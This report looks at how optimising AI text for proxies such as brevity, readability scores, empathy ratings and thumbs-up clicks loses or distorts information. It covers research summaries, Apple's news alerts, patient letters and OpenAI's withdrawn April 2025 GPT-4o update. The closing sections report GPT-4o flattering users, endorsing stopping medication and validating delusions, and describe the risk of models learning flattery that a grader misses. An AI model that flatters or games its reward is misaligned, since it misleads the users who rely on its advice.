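Alyosify and colleagues recalculated the results after raising the probability the inference model must assign before a deletion from 50 to 99 per cent. The share of text removed fell from 2.8 to 0.7 per cent, but about 60 per cent of the remaining deletions were still harmful. Requiring greater similarity between the sentences raised the harmful share to 88 per cent. Identical sentences imply each other with near certainty, so the errors about shared properties remain even under the strictest thresholds.

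The second version of ELIDE kept both thresholds but restricted where it could delete. Within a list, only text from the same item could justify a deletion. The program no longer deleted sentences for echoing the question, and it kept very short sentences, verse, scripts and dialogue. It also became better at finding the ends of sentences and protecting qualifiers.

On the same 2,010 answers, the new version made 298 deletions, of which 5 per cent were harmful. This figure understates the harm, because the team had designed the restrictions by reading those answers. On two sets of new prompts, 8 and 12 per cent of deletions were harmful, or 37 of 363 in total. The team had planned to claim that ELIDE rarely does harm only if the upper end of the 95 per cent confidence interval was at most 10 per cent. It was 13.7 per cent, so they do not make that claim.

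The first version made about 30 harmful deletions per 100 answers on the public prompts. If a tenth of the second version's deletions are harmful, it would make one or two per 100 answers. But it removed only about 1 per cent of the text on the larger set of new prompts. Only 2 to 6 per cent of sentences in ordinary answers are repetition, so a developer who wants to shorten answers by a third has to remove content.

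The team did the reading itself, and outside readers might have judged differently. The team also tested ELIDE on sentences altered so that hiding them would lose information. ELIDE caught nearly all changes to numbers and names, but it would have hidden 49 per cent of the sentences in which only a modal verb, such as "may" or "must", had changed. In a summary of research, changing "may reduce pain" to "reduces pain" can turn a cautious result into an overstated one.

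### Overgeneralised summaries of research

Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, tested whether summaries keep such limits. They collected 4,900 summaries from ten models. Of these, 4,300 were based on 200 abstracts from leading medical and general science journals, and 600 were based on 100 full medical articles.

A text's conclusions counted as *generalised* if the statement of results had at least one of three features. The first was a generic claim about a whole category, such as "parental warmth is protective", which leaves out how many people it applies to. The second was the present tense, which extends a finding beyond the people studied, and the third was a recommendation to act. Two experts coded the texts. A third coded 100 of them without knowing which came from models, and largely agreed with the first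 two.

One original abstract concluded that weekly doses of dulaglutide, a diabetes drug, controlled blood sugar better than a placebo through 26 weeks among young people with type 2 diabetes. LLaMA 3.3 wrote that the drug "is an effective and safe treatment option" for this purpose. Its summary omits the weekly dosing, the period and the comparison with a placebo, and adds a claim of safety that the original conclusion did not make.

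The next table shows the share of summaries of the 100 medical abstracts that had generalised conclusions. The share among the original abstracts was 20 per cent.

| Model | Simple request | Request to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 2 | 19% | not tested |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 24% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34% | 46% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40% | not tested |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41% | not tested |
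| DeepSeek | 46% | 87% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50% | 56% |
| LLaMA 2 | 51% | not tested |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 80% |
| LLaMA 3.3 | 89% | 93% |

Peters and Chin-Yee report that six of the ten models generalised significantly more than the originals and that no Claude model did. But one of the six, ChatGPT-4.5, was at 41 per cent, only just above Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 40 per cent.

Most models did worse when the prompt told them not to "introduce any inaccuracies", with Claude 3.5 Sonnet the exception. Across all the abstracts, the instruction nearly doubled the odds of a generalised conclusion. Peters and Chin-Yee compare this to people who think of something more because they are trying not to, but they have not tested the idea. Telling the models to work step by step made no significant difference overall. Setting the randomness of the output to its minimum, where the team could control it, cut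 the odds of a generalised conclusion by 76 per cent.

The study compared the models' summaries of full articles with summaries that experts had written for *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors. The models' summaries generalised significantly more than the articles did, but the experts' did not. Utrecht University's *Most leading chatbots routinely exaggerate science findings* describes the chatbots as nearly five times as likely as people to generalise broadly. But the figure, 4.85, is an odds ratio, which exaggerates the difference in likelihood when an outcome is common. For example, if 40 per cent of the human summaries contained generalised conclusions, an odds ratio of 4.85 would mean that 76 per cent of the models' summaries did, which is less than twice as many.

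Peters and Chin-Yee also coded only the grammar of the claims, without checking whether the evidence justified the broader ones. Some of the changes are slight. In one example, a finding that coffee "did not result in" more irregular heartbeats of a certain type became a statement that it "does not significantly increase" them. The percentages therefore show how often models broadened a conclusion, which is more often than they misled readers.

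Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that RLHF may contribute to the loss of qualifiers, because raters may prefer confident and widely applicable answers to hedged ones. The loss would then be a side effect of optimising for approval, but their experiment did not test this because it did not vary how the models were trained.

The study also did not vary the length of its summaries, so it cannot show how much of the problem comes from shortening. The experts' summaries suggest that a writer can condense an article without broadening its conclusions. Extra length does not guarantee detail. In *Not too long do read* (2025), which compares very short summaries of scientific papers, nearly all the models wrote well over the intended length. Their summaries still generally mentioned fewer named things, relative to length, than those written by people.

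The models Peters and Chin-Yee tested are now old, and rates for current ones may differ. *Generics in science communication* (2026) addresses a different question, how laypeople, scientists and language models interpret generic claims.

### Apple's summaries of news alerts

Apple's notification summaries brought the same problems to a mass-market product. The feature, part of Apple Intelligence, condensed several alerts from an app into a line or two. In December 2024, the week it arrived in Britain, a summary under the BBC's name included the words "Luigi Mangione shoots himself". Mangione, who was under arrest for the murder of an American insurance executive, had not shot himself. The BBC complained to Apple and noted that the summary's other two items, on Syria and South Korea, were accurate.

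A similar summary of *New York Times* alerts in November included "Netanyahu arrested", when the newspaper had reported that the International Criminal Court had issued a warrant for the Israeli prime minister's arrest. City AM's *Apple to fix AI tools after being accused of ‘misleading’ headlines* lists two more errors. One alert announced, hours before the final began, that Luke Littler had won the darts world championship, and another falsely stated that the tennis player Rafael Nadal had come out as gay.

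Apple did not respond to the BBC until January, when it promised an update to make clear that AI had written the summaries. Critics replied that a label would not correct false headlines. Later that month, Apple suspended summaries for news and entertainment apps. The BBC's *Apple suspends error-strewn AI generated news alerts* quotes Reporters Without Borders, which wanted the feature to stay off until there was "zero risk" of inaccurate headlines.

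Six months before the complaint, Apple (2024) wrote in an account of its models that summaries "occasionally remove important nuance or other details in ways that are undesirable". It had trained the summariser on examples written by a larger model, after removing poor ones with filters that included limits on length.

People then graded 750 summaries for each use, such as notifications or emails, on five dimensions, and a summary counted as poor if it was poor on any of them. Apple concluded that its summaries were better overall than those of a comparable model. But a sample of this size can easily miss rare errors. If one summary in 1,000 contained a serious falsehood, there would be almost an even chance that a sample of 750 included none, yet many users of a popular phone would see such falsehoods.

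Brevity can explain some of the false headlines better than others. "Netanyahu arrested" looks like a shortening error, because cutting a few words can turn an arrest warrant into an arrest. The Mangione alert is harder to explain because, according to heise online's *False information from Apple Intelligence*, it is unclear what the BBC's original headline was. The alert could come from a lost word or an invented event.

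Combining alerts may also have contributed. TidBITS's *When Are Summaries Valuable?* (2025) describes the feature as merging unrelated stories, or reports that had changed several times during the period covered. The model had access only to the alerts, which are themselves summaries of articles, so a longer summary could still have been wrong.

The model was also small, with about 3 billion parameters, but size alone does not explain its errors. AI Forensics' *On-Device Foundational Biases* (2026) tested it on 900 ambiguous descriptions of social situations, and its summaries contained an invented association in 15 per cent of cases. The figure for a Google model a third of the size was 6 per cent.

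AI Forensics also found a pattern in what Apple's model left out. In summaries of 200 generated news stories, the model mentioned the main character's ethnicity 53 per cent of the time when the character was White, 64 per cent when Black, and over 80 per cent when Hispanic or Asian. Checking each summary only for false statements would not reveal this, since each mention could be accurate.

In July 2025, Apple restored news summaries in a test version of iOS 26. MacRumors' *iOS 26 Beta 4 Reintroduces Notification Summaries for News Apps* (2025) reports that users could choose which categories of app to include, and that Apple labelled the summaries and put them in italics. Apple also said it had improved them. Users who turned on news summaries saw a red warning that summarising "may change the meaning of original headlines" (9to5Mac, *iOS 26 beta 4 re-enables Apple Intelligence notification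 summaries for news apps*). In the same warning, Apple told them to verify the information, which takes longer than reading the original alert.

Google's own version is narrower and summarises only long conversations in messaging apps, according to 9to5Google's *How AI Notification Summaries work on the Pixel 9 and 10* (2025). Android Authority doubts that even this will work well, because conversations can be full of slang, sarcasm and private jokes, and notifications give the model only a few sentences of context.

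## Readability scores and patient-friendly text

Text can also lose information when a developer tries to make it easier to read. The usual proxy for ease of reading is a formula that counts words, sentences and syllables. When doctors in New York used GPT-4 to rewrite hospital discharge summaries at a sixth-grade reading level, other doctors judged the results completely accurate in only 54 of 100 reviews. But an accurate summary is of little use to a patient who cannot understand it. In several later experiments, people understood rewritten letters better than the originals.

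### What the Flesch-Kincaid grade counts

The Flesch-Kincaid grade level estimates the American school grade a reader needs to have reached to understand a text:

grade = 0.39 × (words per sentence) + 11.8 × (syllables per word) − 15.59

Adding one word to the average sentence raises the Flesch-Kincaid grade by about 0.4, and adding one syllable to every tenth word raises it by about 1.2. The formula dates from 1975, when researchers tested 531 US Navy personnel on passages from training manuals. Tanprasert and Kauchak (2021), in *Flesch-Kincaid is Not a Text Simplification Evaluation Metric*, point out that people wrote all of these passages, presumably with few errors.

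The next table gives the grades of four versions of an invented instruction to a patient.

| Version | Grade |
|---|---|
| You may stop taking the blood thinner after three months, provided that a scan shows no remaining clot. | 7.8 |
| You may stop taking the blood thinner after three months. First, a scan must show no remaining clot. | 3.0 |
| You may stop taking the blood thinner after three months. First, a scan must show a clot. | 1.6 |
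| You can stop the blood thinner in three months. | 1.0 |

Splitting the sentence keeps the condition and makes the instruction easier to follow, so the fall in grade from 7.8 to 3.0 reflects a real improvement. Changing "no remaining clot" to "a clot" lowers the grade further, but it reverses the medical advice. The version with the best score omits the scan. The formula doesn't measure meaning or word order, so "Clot a show must scan a first" would get the same grade as the same words in the correct order.

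Tanprasert and Kauchak tested how far such changes could lower the grade. They took the output of five programs that simplify single sentences and inserted a full stop at a random point in each sentence. For one program, Dress-Ls, the average grade fell from 5.0 to 1.4. When they also replaced the longest word in every sentence with "the", the average fell to 0.2.

Two other common measures, which compare the output with simplifications written by people, did little to reveal the damage. SARI, which scores the words a program adds, keeps and deletes, fell from 0.363 to 0.361 with the random full stops. BLEU, which counts matching sequences of words, fell from 0.237 to 0.195. Damaging only a tenth of the sentences gave Dress-Ls the best reading grade of all the programs, and it still led on SARI and BLEU.

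A program that splits many sentences will get a better readability grade even if nobody is trying to cheat. Tanprasert and Kauchak recommend using sentence length and similar counts to describe a program's behaviour, not to rank programs. Researchers still often use the grade to evaluate simplification, according to the survey *Reference-free Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation* (2025), which advises caution.

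American health organisations also recommend target reading grades. *Improving Large Language Models’ Summarization Accuracy by Adding Highlights to Discharge Notes* cites targets of grade 6 from the American Medical Association and grade 7 to 8 from the National Institutes of Health.

### Discharge summaries rewritten by GPT-4

A discharge summary records why a patient was in hospital and what happened there. Doctors write it mainly for other doctors, but American law gives patients access to it. Zaretsky, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Artificial Intelligence to Transform Inpatient Discharge Summaries to Patient-Friendly Language*, used GPT-4 to rewrite 50 randomly chosen summaries from NYU Langone Health hospitals in New York.

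The team spent six weeks and hundreds of attempts on the prompt. Its members worked separately towards a shared goal, a one-page question-and-answer summary readable "at a sixth grade reading level".

| Average | Original | Rewritten |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 1,520 words | 338 words |
| Flesch-Kincaid grade | 11.0 | 6.2 |
| Understandability | 13% | 81% |

The understandability score comes from a 19-item checklist on matters such as clarity, organisation and layout. Two doctors from the research team filled it in, so the score does not show whether patients understood the summaries.

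Twenty-five junior doctors checked the content of the rewritten summaries against the originals. Two doctors reviewed each summary, for a total of 100 reviews. They rated the text completely accurate in 54 reviews and entirely complete in 56, and noted a possible safety risk in 18. Those 18 reviews could concern between 9 and 18 of the 50 summaries.

Omission was the most common inaccuracy, with 24 cases in the 46 reviews that found any inaccuracy. Only four reviews reported invented content. In one of these, the rewritten summary gave chest pain as the reason for going to hospital, although the original account of the stay did not mention it. Another summary left out the patient's nausea, vomiting and two scan findings.

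Zaretsky and colleagues think that optimising the prompt for readability caused much of the omission, because short sentences and a short document leave little room to describe a complicated illness. This is plausible, but they tested only one final prompt, so they could not compare it with one that put completeness first. Some of the omission was also deliberate, because the team had decided to leave out the section on diagnostic tests. Their measure of completeness covered only eight elements, such as dates, diagnoses and procedures, so a summary could omit an abnormal test result and still count as entirely complete.

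The accuracy ratings are also unreliable. The two doctors reviewing each summary agreed on whether it was completely accurate only 48 per cent of the time. If each had called 54 per cent of the summaries accurate at random, they would have agreed about half the time. The study therefore gives a rough idea of how often doctors objected, but not of which summaries were inaccurate. The doctors agreed much more often on completeness, at 88 per cent.

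The team worried less about omitted information than about invented information, because patients can still look up the original summary. But that does little to protect patients who needed the rewritten version because the original was too hard to read, and who have no way of knowing that anything is missing.

A doctor could catch such errors before the patient sees the text, and NYU Langone's *Artificial intelligence model makes doctors’ notes more patient friendly* describes a planned pilot with this kind of review. But reviewers can miss errors in fluent text. In a later NYU Langone pilot, an AI tool drafted accounts of hospital stays for the medical record. Becker's Hospital Review's *How NYU Langone is combating ‘automation bias’* reports that junior doctors changed a smaller share of the AI drafts than of drafts written by doctors, yet senior doctors then found more errors in the AI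 drafts.

### Whether patients understand more

Doctors' ratings cannot show how much information patients take in. In Healthcare in Europe's *AI tools to simplify medical reports for patients* (2026), Paloma Martínez, a computer scientist at Carlos III University of Madrid, says that 46 per cent of Europeans have difficulty understanding medical documents. These readers may learn more from a rewrite that omits a few facts than from the complete original.

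Several experiments support this. In *A Cross-Sectional Study of GPT-4–Based Plain Language Translation of Clinical Notes*, Kumar, Wang and colleagues (2025) had 553 adults read two original discharge summaries and two that GPT-4 had rewritten in plain language. 2 Minute Medicine's *Large language models (LLMs) substantially improved patient comprehension of discharge summaries* reports that the plain versions raised scores on four multiple-choice questions by an average of 1.2 points. The gain was larger among people who reported knowing less about health. However, nearly half of the 1,039 enrolled participants did not finish, and the dropouts were disproportionately Black and without a bachelor's degree. The team had selected the prompts that gave the most readable and comprehensive versions, so routine use might bring less benefit.

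Comprehension can improve even when the readability score does not. In *Comprehension of an artificial intelligence-generated discharge letter versus a traditional discharge letter*, Bert, Rosset and colleagues (2026) tested an invented Italian discharge letter on 341 adults. Half read the original, and half read a version that GPT-4 was instructed to write with simpler language, a clearer structure and explicit explanations. The median score on a five-point comprehension test was 2 for the original and 4 for the rewritten letter. Among people with no background in healthcare, the medians were 1 and 3.5.

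Yet on the Gulpease index, an Italian readability formula in which higher scores mean easier text, the original letter scored 49.9 and the rewritten one 48.6. A developer who chose by this score would have picked the original, which people understood less well. The formula counts letters, words and sentences, so explaining a diagnosis or putting instructions in a sensible order does not in itself raise the score. Readers of the rewritten letter were not significantly better at finding the date of their next appointment.

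A comprehension test can also hide omissions. In *Impact of GPT-4–Generated Discharge Letters on Patients’ Medical Comprehension*, Holderried, Sonanini and colleagues (2026) listed 72 points that patients with three chronic conditions needed to know for their safety. Forty-eight people trained to play patients each read an original letter and a GPT-4 version, then wrote down what mattered. They fully stated 46 per cent of the points from the GPT-4 letters and 38 per cent from the originals. The largest improvement was for medication, from 51 to 67 per cent.

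But these figures cover only 67 of the points. GPT-4 left the other five out of its letters, and the researchers excluded them from the results for both versions. If they had counted those five, the advantage of the GPT-4 letters would have been about 4 percentage points instead of 7, assuming that nobody could state the five from the GPT-4 letters and that readers of the originals did as well on them as on the rest. The GPT-4 letters would still have been better on average, but worse for a patient who needed one of the missing points.

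Simplification helps less when the original already suits its readers. *No overall differences in breast cancer patients' perception and comprehension* (2026) reports a randomised trial with 133 breast cancer patients in Croatia. The trial compared summaries by ChatGPT-4o with existing plain-language summaries from Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence. Comprehension, trust and clarity were about equal for the two sets of summaries.

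Evidence on accuracy remains mixed. MGRI Blog's *Using AI to Simplify Neuroradiology Reports Without Losing Accuracy* describes a May 2026 study in which simplified brain-scan reports were easier to read and had low rates of clinically relevant errors. The ASCO Post reports that in a 2025 trial of simplified CT reports for cancer patients, the model reduced the burden of reading but introduced clinically relevant errors. The Madrid researchers tested four families of small models, with up to 7 billion parameters, and found that all four sometimes removed key details, altered data or wrote incoherently.

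The method of rewriting may matter as much as the model. *Evaluation of a large language model to simplify discharge summaries* used GPT-4o to simplify 20 cardiology summaries, either all at once or one segment at a time. Both methods made the text significantly more readable. Medical experts considered the result complete in 78 per cent of ratings for the all-at-once method and 92 per cent for the segment method. With 60 ratings per method, this difference is only suggestive, but it indicates that a better reading grade can be achieved with less loss of completeness.

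Research has begun to move from test readers to patients in ordinary care. Cheng En Xi (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-generated pre-visit summaries improved communication outcomes in neurosurgical consultations*, reports that patients who received plain-language summaries before a consultation had better interactions with their doctors. Redacción Médica's *¿Merece la pena usar la IA para preparar al paciente* (2026) describes a German study in which preparing patients with AI led to slightly higher satisfaction and shorter consultations. That study did not examine effects on health.

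### Editing doctors' replies for empathy

Developers can also optimise the tone of medical text. Rewriting for empathy tends to add facts, whereas rewriting for readability mostly removes them. In *From Generation to Collaboration*, Luo, Harandizadeh and colleagues (2026) collected 163 questions that prostate cancer patients had sent to a hospital after surgery, along with the doctors' replies, which averaged 66 words. Four models edited the replies to sound more empathetic while keeping their meaning, and LLM judges found the edited version more empathetic than the doctor's in over 90 per cent of comparisons.

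The researchers then used Gemini 2.5 Flash to break each reply into single medical facts and check whether the other version supported them. The originals contained 934 facts, while the edited versions contained between 1,194 and 1,429, depending on the model.

| Editing model | Doctor's facts kept | Facts in the edited reply without support in the doctor's |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 92% | 9.5% |
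| Llama 3.1, Mistral and Qwen3 | 78–80% | 21–25% |

Gemini may have had an advantage because it was checking its own edits. The checks were also too strict. Two researchers reviewed Llama's results and confirmed only 84 per cent of the flagged additions and 73 per cent of the flagged losses.

Short replies gained the most. In replies of under 200 characters, the number of facts rose by 45 per cent with Gemini and 90 per cent with Qwen3, while replies of over 600 characters gained few. Luo and colleagues infer that the models treat a brief reply as incomplete and fill in what seems to be missing. The amount of unsupported new material varied by model. In Mistral's edits, the doctor's reply supported 65 per cent of the facts when it was short and 88 per cent when it was long. For Gemini, the figure stayed between 90 and 95 per cent at every length.

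An unsupported fact may still be true. One model added that a bicycle seat with more cushioning can help, which may well be good advice, but the patient would think it came from the doctor. Two urologists read Llama's 163 edits and identified possible fabrications or clinical inaccuracies in 32 of them. The most common problem was a recommendation for follow-up care that the doctor had not made, which could cause needless worry and appointments.

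When the prompt asked Gemini for "high" empathy, the share of supported facts fell from 91 to 80 per cent, and at "extreme" empathy it was 78 per cent. The share of the doctor's facts kept in the text hardly changed, so checking only for omissions would have missed the decline.

Luo and colleagues also wrote a stricter prompt with explicit rules against such additions. On the 14 questions that needed no patient records, Gemini kept 99 per cent of the doctor's facts with this prompt, compared with 95 per cent with the simpler one. The share of facts in its edits that had support was 93 per cent, compared with 89 per cent. The LLM judges rated the stricter edits as less empathetic, so a developer who selected prompts by empathy score would have chosen the less faithful one.

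### Shorter text and reading effort

Shortening a text leaves fewer words to read, but it may make each remaining word take longer. Cekini, Biondi and colleagues (2026), in *The Cognitive Cost of LLM Writing*, used GPT-5.6 Terra to rewrite 496 news articles, with instructions to keep all the substantive content. They did not ask for shorter articles, but the rewrites were 2.7 per cent shorter on average. They then estimated reading times for both versions, using a model trained on readers' eye movements.

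The predicted reading time per word rose from 229.9 to 233.4 milliseconds, but the total for an article fell slightly, from 117.1 to 115.6 seconds. The increase per word tended to be larger in articles that GPT-5.6 had shortened more, with a correlation of 0.46. The rewrites used longer and rarer words, especially where GPT-5.6 had cut more.

The average reading time per word can rise without a text becoming harder. Suppose the words in a 100-word text take an average of 200 milliseconds each, and an editor removes 20 short ones that take 100 milliseconds each. The average for the other 80 rises to 225 milliseconds, although none of them has become harder and the whole text takes two seconds less to read.

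The predictions are also uncertain. On texts with real eye-movement data, the model's average error was about 15 milliseconds per word, over four times the difference between the two versions. Random errors largely cancel out over 496 pairs, but consistent errors do not, and the model may make consistent errors on AI-written text because it was trained on data from people reading human-written text. Cekini and colleagues did not test whether readers understood the rewrites.

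Even so, the result shows that two proxies can conflict. Cutting short words such as "the" and "of" reduces the word count but raises the average syllables per word, which can worsen the Flesch-Kincaid grade. Writers can avoid this by also choosing simpler words, as in the NYU summaries, which had fewer words and a lower grade.

### What to measure alongside a reading grade

A reading grade can still help find documents that are probably too hard. Before rewriting one, a developer could list the facts its reader needs, including conditions and the qualifiers that summaries of research often lose. The share of these facts kept in the new text measures its completeness. Checking every claim in the new text against the original would also catch invented ones, and doctors could rate how dangerous each error is.

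Adding such scores together can hide a lower score on one of them. *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries* compared 292 pairs of summaries at a Dutch hospital. The median total score was 14 out of 15 for both kinds, but the AI summaries scored lower on completeness (4.5 against 5) and offset this by scoring higher on conciseness. Both reviewers trusted 96 per cent of the doctors' summaries and only 85 per cent of the AI ones.

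Readers similar to the intended patients, including those who struggle most with medical text, should then answer questions about the rewrite. The questions have to cover facts that the rewrite dropped, and someone other than the prompt's author should write them. Otherwise the developer may tune the text to the questions, much as the contractors in Texarkana taught their pupils to the test.

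## Thumbs-up data and the GPT-4o update of April 2025

Unlike readability formulas, ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons record what users think of a text, but users can like an answer that is wrong or gives bad advice. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, after training it partly on these ratings. The update made the model noticeably more *sycophantic*, telling users what they wanted to hear at the expense of accuracy or good advice. OpenAI withdrew the update within days.

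### The release and the rollback

OpenAI first explained the incident in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, published on 29 April, which says the update was meant to make the default personality feel more intuitive and work better across many tasks. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), which OpenAI published on 2 May, adds that the update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, more recent data, and changes to memory, which lets ChatGPT draw on a user's earlier conversations.

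The release began on 24 April and finished the next day. OpenAI did not proactively announce the update because it expected the change to be fairly subtle.

Users soon noticed the change. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) reports that ChatGPT praised almost any idea, however impractical or harmful. One Reddit user wrote that it had described a joke plan to sell excrement on a stick as genius and suggested investing $30,000. Another said it had endorsed their decision to stop taking their medication. OpenAI acknowledged that the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, conceded that GPT-4o had become "too sycophantic and annoying", as Goldman (2025) reports in *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up*. Users' posts don't show how often the model behaved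 this way, and neither of OpenAI's accounts gives a rate.

OpenAI monitored the model over the weekend and by Sunday had decided that its behaviour was unacceptable. Late that night it changed the system prompt as a quick way to reduce the flattery. On Monday 28 April it began restoring an earlier version of GPT-4o, a process that took about 24 hours. Free users got the old version back before paying users, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025).

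### How adding a reward can weaken another

OpenAI trains ChatGPT's models on several rewards at once. These reflect, among other things, whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether users like it, and whether it follows the Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave. The relative weights of the rewards determine which answers training makes more likely.

The April update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI thinks this signal is often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But it believes the update's combined changes weakened the influence of its primary reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. User feedback can favour agreeable answers, so it probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy.

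This can happen even if nobody reduces the weight of the primary reward. Suppose a user asks about a business plan that would lose money on every sale. A candid answer points out the loss, while a flattering one calls the plan inspired. The scores and weights below are invented, and the primary reward always has a weight of 1.

| | Candid answer | Flattering answer | Candid answer's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
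| Primary reward | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Thumbs reward | 0.40 | 0.90 | −0.50 |
| Primary + 0.4 × thumbs | 0.96 | 0.86 | 0.10 |
| Primary + 0.8 × thumbs | 1.12 | 1.22 | −0.10 |

Once the thumbs reward's weight exceeds 0.6, the flattering answer gets the higher combined score, although neither answer's primary score has changed. Training with a weak KL penalty can turn even a 0.1-point lead into a large difference in behaviour, so raising the thumbs weight from 0.4 to 0.8 could replace a strong preference for candour with an equally strong one for flattery.

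The same thumbs reward can help with other requests. If a user asks for a program, a working version will probably get more thumbs-ups than a broken one, so the added reward widens the gap between their scores. If most requests are like this, average quality can rise while answers get worse for the few users who want an honest opinion.

Changes that are harmless alone can also do harm together, which is how OpenAI explains the incident. In the example, a thumbs reward with a weight of 0.4 leaves the candid answer 0.1 points ahead. If another change in the same update adds 0.2 points to the flattering answer, that change alone would also leave the candid answer 0.1 points ahead. With both changes, the flattering answer leads by 0.1 points, and a developer who had tested them separately would have missed this.

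OpenAI calls this explanation an early assessment and says each change "may have played a part". It has seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but has no evidence that this happens broadly. Neither account gives the actual weights or the result of retraining the model without the thumbs reward, so it is unclear how much of the flattery came from that reward. News reports based on the April account, including The Decoder's, blamed the ratings more definitely than OpenAI did in May. Controlled experiments are needed to isolate the effect of training for approval, and some have shown that such training changes accuracy.

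It is also unclear how new OpenAI's use of the clicks was. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, Willison was surprised that the company seemed to be using them this way for the first time, after collecting them for a couple of years. But the April account describes thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback as a regular part of how OpenAI teaches its models to apply the Model Spec. The new part may have been a separate reward based on the clicks. Other companies have used similar signals. Meta, for example, has used users' reactions as a reward.

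### How the update passed its release tests

Before releasing a new version of ChatGPT, OpenAI runs offline evaluations, which are fixed sets of prompts on subjects such as mathematics, coding and personality. Experienced staff also try the model by hand, which the company calls "vibe checks". Safety tests mostly check for direct harm by malicious users. If the results are good, OpenAI runs an A/B test with a small number of users.

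The offline evaluations generally looked good, but none of the release tests specifically measured sycophancy. OpenAI's researchers were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on the chatbot, but their work was not yet part of the release process. Yet OpenAI had already discouraged sycophancy in its Model Spec two months earlier, saying it wanted its models to be more like "a firm sounding board" than a source of praise, as The Decoder's *OpenAI is thinking about a grown-up mode* reports.

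The A/B test could not make up for this, because it had the same fault as the training signal. It recorded thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, users' choices between two answers, and how much people used the product. If users click thumbs-up on flattery during training, they will probably do so during the test too.

A larger test would have measured the thumbs-up rate more precisely, but it would not have shown whether the advice was better. Suppose the update raised the share of rated answers with a thumbs-up from 60 to 63 per cent, and that users rated 100,000 answers from each version. The increase would be about 14 times its standard error, so OpenAI could be almost certain that users clicked thumbs-up more often.

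The staff who tried the model by hand were OpenAI's most independent check. Some reported that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. According to OpenAI, they were more concerned about the change in tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. The company released the update anyway because users in the A/B test had liked it, and later called this the wrong decision. Willison considers it the biggest mistake of the episode.

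The decision was probably harder than it looks in hindsight, since OpenAI had to weigh testers' vague unease against several favourable measurements. However, investigating their concerns might have delayed the release by days or weeks, a much smaller harm than putting a faulty model into a product with 500 million weekly users.

### The case that OpenAI put engagement first

A later *New York Times* investigation, as summarised by The Decoder, reported that a version known internally as HH did better in A/B tests because its users came back more often. OpenAI's Model Behavior team, which was responsible for ChatGPT's tone, warned that HH was sycophantic, but managers approved it because they prioritised engagement. Daily and weekly return rates had become key measures of success under Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT.

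This contradicts OpenAI's statement that hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy. If the *New York Times* is right, the company was specifically warned about the fault that users later complained about. But in both accounts, OpenAI gave favourable user data more weight than staff objections.

The report also gives reason to doubt one of OpenAI's remedies. In its April account, the company blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. But return rates, which cover a longer period than a click does, were higher for HH. If flattery brings people back, measuring for longer will not reveal it. Asking users weeks later whether the advice had worked would be a better test, although many would not reply and some would never find out.

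The April changes also cannot be the only cause of ChatGPT's sycophancy. By March, Altman was receiving emails from users who felt that the chatbot understood them as nobody had before, and in some of their conversations it was validating delusions. The March version that OpenAI restored in the rollback had sycophancy problems too. The *New York Times* identified nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, and three of these people died. The withdrawn update was in general use for only a few days, so these figures are weak evidence of its effects.

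OpenAI had answered part of this criticism in its May account. It accepted responsibility for interpreting users' feedback correctly, and said it had not focused enough on how many people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice. It also promised several changes:

- Problems such as hallucination, deception, unreliability and a bad personality can now block a release, even if the evidence is qualitative and the A/B test looks good.
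- The release process will include tests for sycophancy, along with better offline evaluations and A/B tests.
- Hands-on testing will count for more in the final decision, and some volunteers may get to try new versions early.
- OpenAI will announce even small updates and describe their known limitations.

The April account had also promised users more control, including a choice of default personalities.

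### Measurements of sycophancy since the update

Three months later, OpenAI published the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety report for its next major model. It describes how the company scored answers in realistic conversations for sycophancy and used the score as a reward in training. OpenAI trained the model this way rather than changing the system prompt again because prompts have a more limited effect.

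On a fixed set of prompts, the latest version of GPT-4o had a sycophancy score of 0.145, where lower is better. GPT-5's fast model scored 0.052 and its reasoning model 0.040. In early A/B tests, the fast model gave sycophantic answers 69 per cent less often than GPT-4o to free users and 75 per cent less often to paying users. These percentages do not show how common the problem was, since a fall from 10 to 3 per cent of answers and a fall from 1 to 0.3 per cent are both 70 per cent reductions.

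The sycophancy score is also a proxy, and training on it applies optimisation pressure. *GPT-5s Are Alive* accepts that making the flattery less blatant was a large improvement, but warns that a model trained this way may learn to flatter users without their noticing. If OpenAI used the same grader for training and testing, a low score could partly mean that the model had learned forms of sycophancy the grader misses. The measurements on real conversations make a large improvement more plausible, but they also depend on recognising sycophancy correctly. It would help to run a different kind of test, such as checking whether the model sticks to a correct answer when a user disagrees.

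OpenAI then turned to related harms. In October 2025, it worked with more than 170 mental health experts on how ChatGPT responds to distress, and its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* introduced a test for emotional reliance. According to The Decoder, OpenAI also made ChatGPT's tone warmer that month because users missed the friendliness of GPT-4o. OpenAI reported that its next fast model, GPT-5.1 Instant, did slightly worse than the October version of GPT-5 on the evaluations of emotional reliance and mental health.

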